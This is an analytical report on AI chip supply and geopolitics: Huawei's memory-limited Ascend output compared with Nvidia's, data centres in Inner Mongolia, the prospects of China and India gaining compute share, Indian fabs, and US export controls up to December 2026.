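### How far to trust the estimate

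The model depends heavily on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will use for HBM. CXMT doesn't publish these numbers. If it used 200,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028 instead of 100,000, Huawei's output would roughly double, to 2% of Nvidia's. But reaching 10% at the same yield would take about a million wafers a month, twice CXMT's expected capacity for all kinds of memory. The conclusion that Huawei will be far behind in 2028 is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 1%.

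The 2026 figure is also sensitive to timing. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's numbers as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of each year and assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions reduce the estimate of chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 by a factor of four. They seem sensible, but the estimate would change considerably if CXMT started slightly faster.

SemiAnalysis has underestimated Huawei before. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 and could not reach a million without more foreign HBM. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026. It still had some foreign memory left, but it also designed a chip that didn't need HBM. SemiAnalysis had considered this option but thought memory other than HBM was too slow for leading models.

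Shipments so far suggest that Epoch AI's own figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 may be a little high. To reach it, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. The figure includes 320,000 950DTs, most of which may slip into 2027 on Xu's schedule. Without the 950DTs, the total would be 1.18 million, roughly what Huawei would ship if it kept up its first-half pace.

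For decode, memory speed is a better measure of chip output than arithmetic. By this measure, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. The 2028 figure is triple the one based on arithmetic.

Huawei could also make more chips without HBM. The 1% estimate for 2028 excludes such chips, although they are the largest group in 2026. If Huawei made 2 million of them in 2028, each as fast as an H100, its total output would triple to about 3 million H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's. Huawei's published plans don't include this, but it has changed its plans before when memory was short. Smuggled HBM would also help, but even ten times the amount China makes for Huawei would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

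Over the longer run, Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic to fit more transistors in the same area without printing them smaller. Huawei is using it first in a 2026 phone processor and reports a 54% increase in transistor density. Its first AI chip with stacked logic is due in 2030.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone processors because they are larger and hotter. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. Bonding two untested dies would produce a working pair about 49% of the time at the smaller size and 1% at the larger. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, so the 1% figure is pessimistic. Cooling would still be a problem, because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with about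 ten for a phone processor. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, with layers each much denser than SMIC's.

### One product cycle or four years

Some people think China is much closer. In 2025 Jensen Huang said that China was "right behind us" and "very, very close". He was then lobbying to be allowed to sell more chips there, and his claim supported the argument that restrictions were failing. But there was some evidence for this view. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the memory speed of Chinese chips had been improving by 24% a year, compared with about 13% for other chips. If those rates continued, they wrote, Chinese chips could match foreign ones in memory speed as soon as the next generation, though they expected China to remain at least one generation behind overall.

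In the next generation, Nvidia's advantage in memory speed grew from 2.5 times to 5.5 times. Huawei's best rose from 3.2 terabytes a second on the 910C to 4 on the 950DT, while Nvidia's rose from 8 on Blackwell to 22 on Rubin. The earlier trend probably reflected how far behind Chinese chips had started, and Huawei has since lost easy access to foreign memory.

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the release of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. It compared Nvidia's Rubin, which does 35 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second) in 4-bit arithmetic, with Huawei's Ascend 950, which does 2. A system of 4,096 Ascend 960s can do 16,000 petaflops, or about 4 per chip, according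 to Huawei (2026). If the 960DT arrives on time, Rubin will be only about 9 times as fast as Huawei's best chip.

Huawei's Ascend 960 is about as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, a lag of more than four years. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, should roughly match Nvidia's B200 of 2024, so Huawei seems likely to stay about four years behind on this measure. The lag may be shorter in memory speed, since the 970 is supposed to reach 14.4 terabytes a second, which is between the speeds of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips.

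Releasing the 960 earlier might not add much to China's total compute either. The 4,096-chip system has a petabyte of HBM and 8,000 petaflops of 8-bit compute, or about 8 trillion operations a second per gigabyte. The smaller version of the 950DT has 96 gigabytes and performs about 10 trillion operations a second per gigabyte. As long as HBM supply limits production, Huawei would get slightly less compute from the same memory by making 960s. Buyers would still benefit, because they could do the same work with fewer chips.

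### Leading the home market with a small share of the world's compute

Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market for AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported by TechNode. Four other Chinese companies, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, together had 19%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the total for Chinese suppliers above half in July.

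Xu said in September that Huawei had passed Nvidia in China, based on data Huawei had collected. He gave no figures, and IDC's numbers for the first half don't support his claim. He may have been right by the time he spoke, since Nvidia's shipments to China had fallen by 44% in a year while Huawei's had nearly doubled.

Part of Huawei's gain in market share comes from Nvidia's decline. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, down from about 1.2 million a year earlier. If its shipments had not fallen, Huawei's 572,000 chips would have been about 23% of the market instead of 28%. Market share can therefore rise quickly without a similar rise in the compute China makes.

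If foreign companies stopped selling AI chips in China, Chinese suppliers would have the whole home market but would make less than 5% of the combined output of China and Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of Chinese AI compute, which implies that all Chinese suppliers together would make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s that year. Their share of world output would be even smaller, because that total also includes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

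Chinese suppliers can't sell much abroad while they are short of chips at home. Xu said Huawei couldn't meet Chinese demand and was sending only small quantities to other countries. Liao expects six or seven Chinese AI developers to want clusters of roughly 200,000 chips each within two years. Seven such clusters would need 1.4 million chips of the scarcer training version, a number close to the total Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

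### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the practical effect of these limits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the data centre's growth through satellite images, mainly by checking whether the cooling-tower fans are turning.

| Date | Buildings running | H100e | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
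| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 5 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Horinger more than quadrupled its compute in 14 months, which shows that China can build large data centres quickly. But at its estimated 2026 rate of production, Nvidia would add as much compute as Horinger now has in about 31 hours. The 36,000 B200s that Aolani planned to install in Malaysia for ByteDance would also match Horinger's compute, since each B200 counts as about 2.3 H100 equivalents.

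Huawei designed the chips at Horinger, but many of their parts are probably foreign. Epoch AI thinks the site uses the Ascend 910B and 910C, and TSMC made a large share of the dies for both. The fifth building should be the first with the 950DT. The building has room for 100,000 chips, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will install about 76,000, because other buildings in the area are about 76% full. Those chips would add computing power equivalent to only about 37,000 Nvidia H100s but need 135 megawatts. That is 3.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with 2.1 in the buildings running now, mainly because the 950DT does less arithmetic than the 910C.

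A data centre with Huawei chips at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is larger than Horinger and may be used by ByteDance. It has about 123,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), which projects 388,000 by late 2027. Expanding that much with 910Cs would take about 350,000 more of them, most of the 430,000 that Huawei can make from its remaining foreign memory. The expansion therefore probably depends on CXMT producing enough HBM for newer chips, or on ByteDance finding chips elsewhere.

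## Whether economic growth will move compute to China and India

Over several decades, economic growth might affect where compute is located more than Huawei's present shortage of memory does. Rich countries are ageing and growing slowly, while China and India together have more than a third of the world's people. If those two countries came to produce most of the world's output and employ most of its engineers, companies would have good reasons to put data centres and chip factories there. The present concentration of AI chips in American data centres and of chipmaking in Taiwan might then be temporary.

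Long-range economic projections are the main support for this claim. Goldman Sachs' *The global economy in 2075* projects that China will overtake the United States as the largest economy around 2035 and that India will be second by 2075. By then China's GDP would be $57 trillion, India's $52.5 trillion and America's $51.5 trillion, according to Business Insider's *Move over America*. Both countries also train many engineers. Researchers at Georgetown University counted about 3.6 million science and engineering graduates in China in 2020 and 2.6 million in India, compared with 0.8 million in the United States.

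These are projections of output and counts of graduates, so any conclusion about compute drawn from them is an inference. It holds only if other economies decline, compute follows economic size, and India can turn its growth into chips.

### Whether other economies are declining

Advanced economies' share of world output is falling because they are growing more slowly than the world as a whole. No large rich economy is shrinking, though. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected advanced economies as a group to grow by 2.1% that year and 1.9% the next (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

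The table shows how long each economy's share would take to double or halve if growth continued indefinitely at the rates the IMF forecasts for 2027. The October forecasts for the world, India, China and the United States come from IANS's *IMF raises India's growth forecast to 7 pc* (2026). The July forecasts for the euro area and Japan come from Newsquawk's *IMF lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 3.0%*.

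| Economy | Growth in 2027 | Effect on its share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| World | 3.4% | |
| India | 7.0% | Doubles in 20 years |
| China | 4.0% | Doubles in 120 years |
| United States | 2.3% | Halves in 65 years |
| Euro area | 1.2% | Halves in 32 years |
| Japan | 0.7% | Halves in 26 years |

The growth argument is far stronger for India than for China. The IMF has raised its medium-term outlook for India, citing the country's young population and large domestic market, but expects China's growth to slow from 5.0% in 2025 to 4.0% in 2027. If it slowed by another percentage point, China would be growing more slowly than the world economy.

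China's population is already falling. In 2024, the United Nations projected that it would fall from 1.42 billion to about 1.26 billion in 2050 and 630 million in 2100. India's population would peak at about 1.7 billion in the early 2060s, and the United States' would grow slowly throughout the century. The figures for 2100 depend on birth rates that nobody can predict, but the workforce of 2045 is easier to project because most of those workers have already been born. If an ageing, shrinking population makes an economy decline, China is at greater risk than the United States.

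Goldman Sachs's date for China overtaking the United States, 2035, also looks too early. In a VoxEU article on the projections, Goldman's economists put China's GDP at close to 80% of America's in 2022. By 2025 it was about 63%, based on IMF estimates of $19.4 trillion for China and $30.6 trillion for the United States. To draw level by 2035, China's GDP in dollars would have to grow about 4.7% a year faster than America's. The IMF forecasts that China will grow only 1.7 percentage points faster in 2027, and at that pace it would catch up in the early 2050s. That date would come sooner if the yuan strengthened and later if it weakened.

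The bank's economists warned that projecting so far ahead is risky, and some of their 2011 forecasts were far off. China, India and Indonesia did slightly better than forecast, while Russia, Brazil and the rest of Latin America did much worse. In the early 2000s, Goldman Sachs had grouped Brazil and Russia with China and India as the rising economies of the century.

Even on favourable assumptions, China and India won't produce most of the world's output soon. They produced about 20% of it in 2025 at market exchange rates, and if they kept growing at the rates in the table, they would reach half in about 60 years. Economists often adjust for the lower cost of living in poorer countries, which raises the two countries' present share to about 28% and shortens the time to reach half to about 33 years. Both estimates are probably too short, because world growth would speed up as fast-growing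 countries became a larger part of the world economy, making it harder for China and India to keep gaining share.

GDP unadjusted for local prices is the better guide to how much compute a country can buy, because Nvidia's chips cost about as much in India as anywhere else, even though haircuts and rent are cheap there. Exchange rates can also cancel out years of growth. India slipped to sixth place among the world's economies in 2026, with a GDP of about $4.15 trillion, according to Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026*, even though it was growing faster than any of the five ahead of it.

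### Whether compute follows economic size

Taiwan produces less than 1% of the world's economic output but has about 45% of its capacity for making advanced logic chips. The table compares each economy's share of output with its shares of chipmaking capacity and installed AI compute. The output shares are based on IMF estimates at market exchange rates. The capacity shares come from the OECD's count of logic chips below 20 nanometres, and the compute shares come from Epoch AI's customs data.

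| Economy | World output, 2025 | Advanced logic capacity, 2025 | AI compute added since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 24% | 72% |
| European Union | 18% | Small, mainly Intel in Ireland | Part of the remaining 18% |
| China | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| Japan | 4% | Almost none | Part of the remaining 18% |
| India | 3.5% | None | Part of the remaining 18% |
| Taiwan | 0.8% | 45% | Part of the remaining 18% |

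The European Union, Japan, India and Taiwan share the remaining 18% of compute with Malaysia, the Gulf states, Britain, Canada and other countries, so the EU's share must be well below its 18% of world output.

Ordinary computing follows economic size much more closely than AI compute does. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) counts 33.4 million installed servers of all kinds in the United States, 21.2 million in China and 2.0 million in India. China has 63% as many servers as the United States, which happens to match the ratio of their GDPs, but it has received only about 14% as much AI compute. India has 6% as many servers as the United States, less than half of what its GDP would predict, and Germany and Japan fall short by about as much.

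Demand for ordinary servers roughly follows the size of an economy, because banks, shops and offices buy most of them. Most AI chips go to a handful of companies that can put them wherever power and permits are available. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. With so little revenue, the Chinese companies would struggle to pay for as many chips as American companies buy, even if they could buy them freely.

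American export controls also help keep China's share of AI compute below its 17% share of world output, but it is hard to say how much of the gap they explain. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Their share had been falling, even though China's economy was growing faster than America's throughout. Undisclosed systems could account for part of the gap. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, and the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. But Epoch AI's customs-based figure would have to omit a very large number of chips for undisclosed systems to explain the whole gap.

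Small economies have overtaken large ones in chipmaking before. When Samsung became the biggest maker of memory chips in 1992, South Korea's economy was less than a tenth the size of Japan's. TSMC passed Intel even though Taiwan's market was far too small to fill the company's fabs. Both companies sold worldwide, so the size of their home economies hardly mattered.

A company that can't trade freely needs a big home market. Huawei can sell expensive chips from a low-yield process because China has enough customers to keep several chip designers in business, and those customers have few alternatives. No small country could support a memory maker, a foundry and an EUV programme on domestic demand alone. Economic size would matter more if the world split into blocs that refused to trade chips with each other. China could probably sustain a complete industry in that case, but India would be much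 less able to, since its economy is about a fifth the size of China's.

### India's fabs and packaging plants

Tata Electronics is building India's first commercial fab at Dholera, in Gujarat, with technology from Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry. The central government is paying half of the project's cost of about $11 billion. *India's first Aatmanirbhar Chip Fab* (Pereira, 2025) gives the fab's design capacity as up to 50,000 wafers a month.

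When India's government approved Tata's chip plant in Dholera in 2024, it hoped for the first chips by the end of 2026. The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, now expects the first wafer in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) reports that Tata has since signed up several foreign partners to speed up the work.

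Tata had advertised the fab as a 28-nanometre plant, but it will reportedly begin at 90 nanometres (Hsiao, 2026, *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*). The leading manufacturers introduced 90-nanometre chips around 2004. That process fits roughly 1.5 million transistors on a square millimetre, less than 1% as many as TSMC's N3P. At 90 nanometres, the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 would cover about 53,000 square millimetres, or three-quarters of a wafer.

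Starting with an old process is sensible for a company that has never run a fab. Engineers can learn to control yield on a process with known faults, and many products still use chips made with old processes, including cars, appliances and power supplies. But the business is small compared with AI chips. If Dholera sold its full capacity of 50,000 wafers a month at $3,000 each, which is a typical price for 28 nanometres and high for 90, its revenue would be $1.8 billion a year, or about what TSMC takes in every four days.

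India has made faster progress in packaging. Five of its 12 approved plants were in commercial production by September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world*, 2026). All five work on wafers or dies made elsewhere, because Dholera is unfinished. CG Semi's plant at Sanand, also in Gujarat, was the third to open in 2026 (Hsiao, *India launches third semiconductor plant as CG Semi begins commercial production*, 2026). It cost $870 million and could package 200 million chips a year at launch (Stan, *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*, 2026). In September, the Indian companies CDIL and Suchi Semicon each started production at a plant of their own (Kumar, *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units*, 2026).

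Most of the 200 million chips from CG Semi's Indian plant will be small, cheap parts that don't need advanced packaging, so it means little that they outnumber the AI chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 by about 34 to 1. Ordinary packaging could still be a useful first step, as it was for Malaysia and Taiwan, which both began with assembly work decades ago. But it may not lead to advanced chipmaking, since Malaysia has packaged chips for foreign companies since the 1970s and still has no leading-edge fab.

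In the chip industry, India is strongest in design. The government estimates that India has about a fifth of the world's chip design engineers. Most of them work for foreign companies such as Intel, Qualcomm, AMD and Nvidia, and some work on chips for the most advanced nodes. These companies pay salaries in India but keep the profits from the designs they own. An Indian company designing its own AI chip could hire from this pool and have TSMC manufacture the chip, as Nvidia does, so it wouldn't need an Indian fab. It would still have to compete with Nvidia's advantages in software and reserved manufacturing capacity.

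A fab mainly needs process engineers, equipment technicians and nearby suppliers, so having skilled chip designers doesn't make it much easier to run one. A fab also needs very steady electricity, because a dip of a fraction of a second can ruin wafers being processed. Water is less of an obstacle than people often think. Processing a wafer takes very roughly 8,000 litres, so the Dholera fab at full capacity would use about 13 million litres a day, about what 100,000 people use at home. Gujarat is dry, but canals can supply that much, and the fab can recycle a large part of it. The supply does have to be reliable during droughts.

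### India as a host for other companies' chips

India can add data centres much faster than fabs, because a data centre mostly needs land, electricity, network connections and chips made elsewhere.

The Indian government's own programme, the IndiaAI Mission, is small. Approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, it pays part of the cost when start-ups and universities rent GPUs from Indian cloud companies. It offered about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, and in February 2026 the government promised 20,000 more. If all 58,000 were as fast as an H100, they would provide less computing power than the chips Nvidia is estimated to produce in a day in 2026. The programme makes research affordable for people who could not otherwise do it, but it isn't large enough to support an Indian rival to OpenAI.

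Private plans are much bigger. In October 2025 Google announced that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a data centre hub at Visakhapatnam. Microsoft followed with $17.5 billion over four years for its cloud and AI business in India. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, have each spoken of investing about $100 billion or more over seven to ten years, including in power plants. Announcements of this size are often partly hopes rather than firm plans, and companies can spread the spending over more years or cancel it.

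Aolani's planned servers in Malaysia would cost about $69,000 per B200. If Google spent its entire $15 billion on servers at that price, with nothing left for buildings, cables or power, it could buy about 216,000 B200s. That is about 500,000 H100e, or eight days of Nvidia's production.

Electricity is unlikely to stop India from hosting far more compute than it does now. A gigawatt data centre running at full load all year would use about 9 terawatt-hours, less than half a percent of what India generates. Local grids are a bigger problem than national supply, because the site needs the whole gigawatt in one place, day and night. Cooling in a hot country also takes extra energy or a lot of water, and India has about 18% of the world's people but only 4% of its fresh water. A coastal site like Visakhapatnam could use desalinated seawater.

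The difference between hosting and making also affects how much influence a country gets. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts a country's positions in the AI supply chain in two ways, by where companies have their headquarters and by where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of those activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnam has four positions on its territory and one through its own companies. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link alone gives a government control. They also distinguish what a country's policies mention from what the country has. For example, India's policy documents mention eight elements of AI talent, but that doesn't mean India leads in any of them.

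If Google's hub opens as planned, India will be able to tax it and regulate data stored there, but Google will decide who can use the chips. India would benefit, but its position would be weaker than Taiwan's, because Google could build its next data centre in another country, while no other country could quickly replace TSMC's fabs.

### How fast a country would have to grow

A country's share of new compute rises only if its additions grow faster than the world's. If the country's additions multiply by *g* each year and the world's by *w*, then after *t* years:

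share = starting share × (*g*/*w*)^*t*

The time it takes for the share to double is:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(*g*/*w*)

World additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. With *w* at 2.5, the formula gives these results:

| Growth in the country's additions | Effect on its share |
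|---|---|
| 2.25-fold a year | Halves in 6.6 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | No change |
| 2.75-fold a year | Doubles in 7.3 years |
| 3-fold a year | Doubles in 3.8 years |
| 3.5-fold a year | Doubles in 2.1 years |

Compute is growing so fast worldwide that a country can more than double its own every year and still fall behind. Economic growth of a few percent is tiny by comparison. If India's compute additions outgrew the world's by the same ratio as its economy is expected to outgrow the world economy in 2027, India would take 20 years to double its share. Decisions by a few companies or a change in export rules could have a much larger effect within a year or two.

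Rapid growth also makes an existing lead less secure. When additions grow 2.5-fold a year, each year's new chips make up about 60% of all chips installed by the end of that year (1 − 1/2.5). A country that started with no AI chips and received half of one year's additions would end that year with 30% of the world's total. Keeping America's 72% share therefore depends mainly on its companies continuing to buy chips.

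Growth at this pace can't continue for long. A country whose additions grew 2.75-fold a year would take about 14.5 years to double its share twice, and by then the world's annual additions would be nearly 600,000 times today's. Power and money would run out well before that. Once the industry slows, differences in national growth matter more. If world additions grew by 20% a year, a country would need 32% annual growth to double its share in seven years. If world additions grew only as fast as the world economy, India's ordinary economic growth alone could double its share in 20 years.

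Economic growth is therefore more likely to move compute to China and India in a mature AI industry than during the present boom. Steel and cars are mature industries, and China makes more of both than any other country. But TSMC has kept production of leading-edge chips in Taiwan since before the AI boom began, so slower growth in AI might not be enough to move that production.

### How long China and India would need

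How much compute China hosts will depend mostly on politics. It has the electricity, since it generates more than twice as much as the United States, and Horinger's growth shows how fast it can build. If China could buy foreign chips freely, its share of new compute could rise within a few years from about 10% to 17%, which is its share of world output, though its AI companies would need more revenue or state support to pay for the chips. Without foreign chips, its share is likely to fall before it rises, because its own factories can't keep up with the growth in compute worldwide.

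China could plausibly match the United States and its suppliers in AI chip production in the 2040s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's roughly 200-fold lead over what Huawei can make with Chinese memory to halve by 2028. If the gap kept halving every two years, it would close around 2041. This projection extends a trend far beyond the two estimates it is based on, and it leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips. A working Chinese EUV machine in the early 2030s could help China catch up sooner. A slower economy and a shrinking workforce could delay it, since the state would have less money for subsidies as the number of pensioners rose.

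In the 2030s, India could host a share of the world's AI compute equal to its 3.5% share of world output. In 2026, 3.5% of Nvidia's production alone would be equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, enough to fill 0.7 gigawatts of data centres with Blackwell chips. If the amount of compute added worldwide kept growing 2.5-fold a year and chips became twice as energy-efficient every two years, India would have to add about 7 gigawatts in 2030 alone. All its data centres had a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025. India probably can't build that fast by 2030, but it would have a good chance of reaching 3.5% a few years later if worldwide compute additions grew more slowly and most of the announced projects went ahead.

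India is unlikely to make leading AI chips before the 2040s using its own companies' technology. SMIC, the closest precedent, took about 17 years to get from 90-nanometre chips to 7-nanometre ones, with a larger home market and heavy state support. At that pace Tata would reach 7 nanometres around 2045, and TSMC will have moved far beyond today's processes by then. India can buy EUV machines, which SMIC can't, so it might go faster if it found customers to pay for them.

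A foreign manufacturer could bring advanced chipmaking to India sooner. Japan had no leading-edge logic production when TSMC began building at Kumamoto in 2022, and TSMC expects to make 3-nanometre chips there in 2028. Intel and Tata agreed in December 2025 to explore making and packaging some Intel products in India, though neither committed to an advanced process. If Intel, Samsung or TSMC decided in the next few years to build an advanced fab in India, the fab could be producing AI chips by the mid-2030s. The technology and most of the profits would still belong to the foreign company.

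## How export controls and countermeasures redirect chips

A change in export rules can move compute between countries within weeks, while economic growth does so over decades. On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. By early December, Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they couldn't ship servers already on order (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, *No Red Flags*, 2026).

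China has also held back minerals that American industry needs, and it limits how many Nvidia chips its companies may import. Exporting Nvidia chips to China therefore requires permission from both the American and Chinese governments, and since late 2025 the Chinese government has often been stricter.

### How the American rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether a chip needs a licence mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

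TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category starts at 4,800. BIS also looks at TPP per square millimetre of silicon, so that companies can't avoid the limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of one big one.

Chip designers make chips that fall just below such thresholds. The first rules, in October 2022, covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. BIS dropped the link-speed condition a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, before the United States restricted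 them too, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is roughly $80,000 per H100e, more than twice the price of an actual H100, although the buyers were also paying for the H20's memory.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Huawei has been on it since 2019. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, so foundries now need a licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. A listed company can still buy through an unlisted one, which is reportedly how Huawei got its dies from TSMC. A 2025 rule would have extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but BIS suspended it during trade talks with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension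 of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Under the foreign direct product rule, some goods made abroad with American technology need an American licence, even if they never enter the United States. TSMC uses American design software and machines, so BIS can forbid it to make AI chips for Huawei. The rule is powerful because nearly every advanced fab depends on American tools.

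The United States needed help from the countries that make lithography machines to restrict their sale to China. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 it began to require licences for ASML's better DUV machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while they could, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

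### The main changes since 2022

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools going to China | Nvidia sold China chips with slower links |
| October 2023 | Wider limits on chips | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory | Huawei used memory stockpiled earlier |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system | The new administration dropped it in May |
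| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Smuggling grew. The US relented in July, but China then restricted imports |
| December 2025 | Approval in principle for H200 sales | China restricted imports again |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting chips to Chinese companies, and for five more countries | Suppliers halted deliveries to Southeast Asia |

The December 2024 memory controls have probably constrained Huawei more than any other measure since it lost access to TSMC. They cover South Korean memory through the foreign direct product rule. But companies had expected the controls for months, so Chinese buyers had time to stockpile.

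The diffusion rule would have affected far more countries. Close allies could have bought chips freely, while most other countries, including India and the Gulf states, would each have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with extra allowances for approved companies. BIS never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

### Why few H200s have reached mainland China

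President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of such sales, which the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse. The conditions in the Federal Register cap a chip's sales to China at half of its sales to users in the United States and require its maker to show that the orders won't take foundry capacity away from American customers. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff on them.

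The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000. The combined limit of a million H200s would provide nearly as much compute as all Chinese manufacturers are likely to produce in 2026, but would be only about 4% of Nvidia's output.

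Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). In August China let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping the chips but did not explain why.

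Reuters reported that about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for China's approval. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so only the Chinese government is keeping those chips from the mainland. But the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If that covered all 600,000, they cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Sales in earlier quarters seem to have been small, so Reuters's figure may be much too high. If it is right, the chips China is leaving unused have more than half as much compute as its own factories will make this year.

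### The rules in December 2026

| Destination | What a buyer of advanced AI chips needs |
|---|---|
| China | A licence, with case-by-case review for the H200 and likely refusal for faster chips |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | A licence, unless the company or its parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Saudi Arabia | A licence |
| United Arab Emirates | No licence for the government and approved companies |
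| India | No licence in most cases |
| Any foreign data centre renting substantial compute to Chinese companies | A licence |

The exemption for the United Arab Emirates dates from July 2026 and covers the Emirati company G42 and American companies operating there, such as Amazon and xAI, as Freifeld reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The Commerce Department's reasons included the country's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. Saudi Arabia didn't get the same exemption, but its projects are going ahead under licence. In October, Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

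India gained more from the repeal of the diffusion rule than most countries, because no national limit replaced the old one. An Indian cloud company can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. That could change, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list of five. BIS chose those five because it thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted, so if smugglers moved their business to India, Indian buyers might need licences too.

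### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to receive these chips anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026) explains. ByteDance could therefore legally lease Aolani's servers in Malaysia, but it would have needed a licence to install its own.

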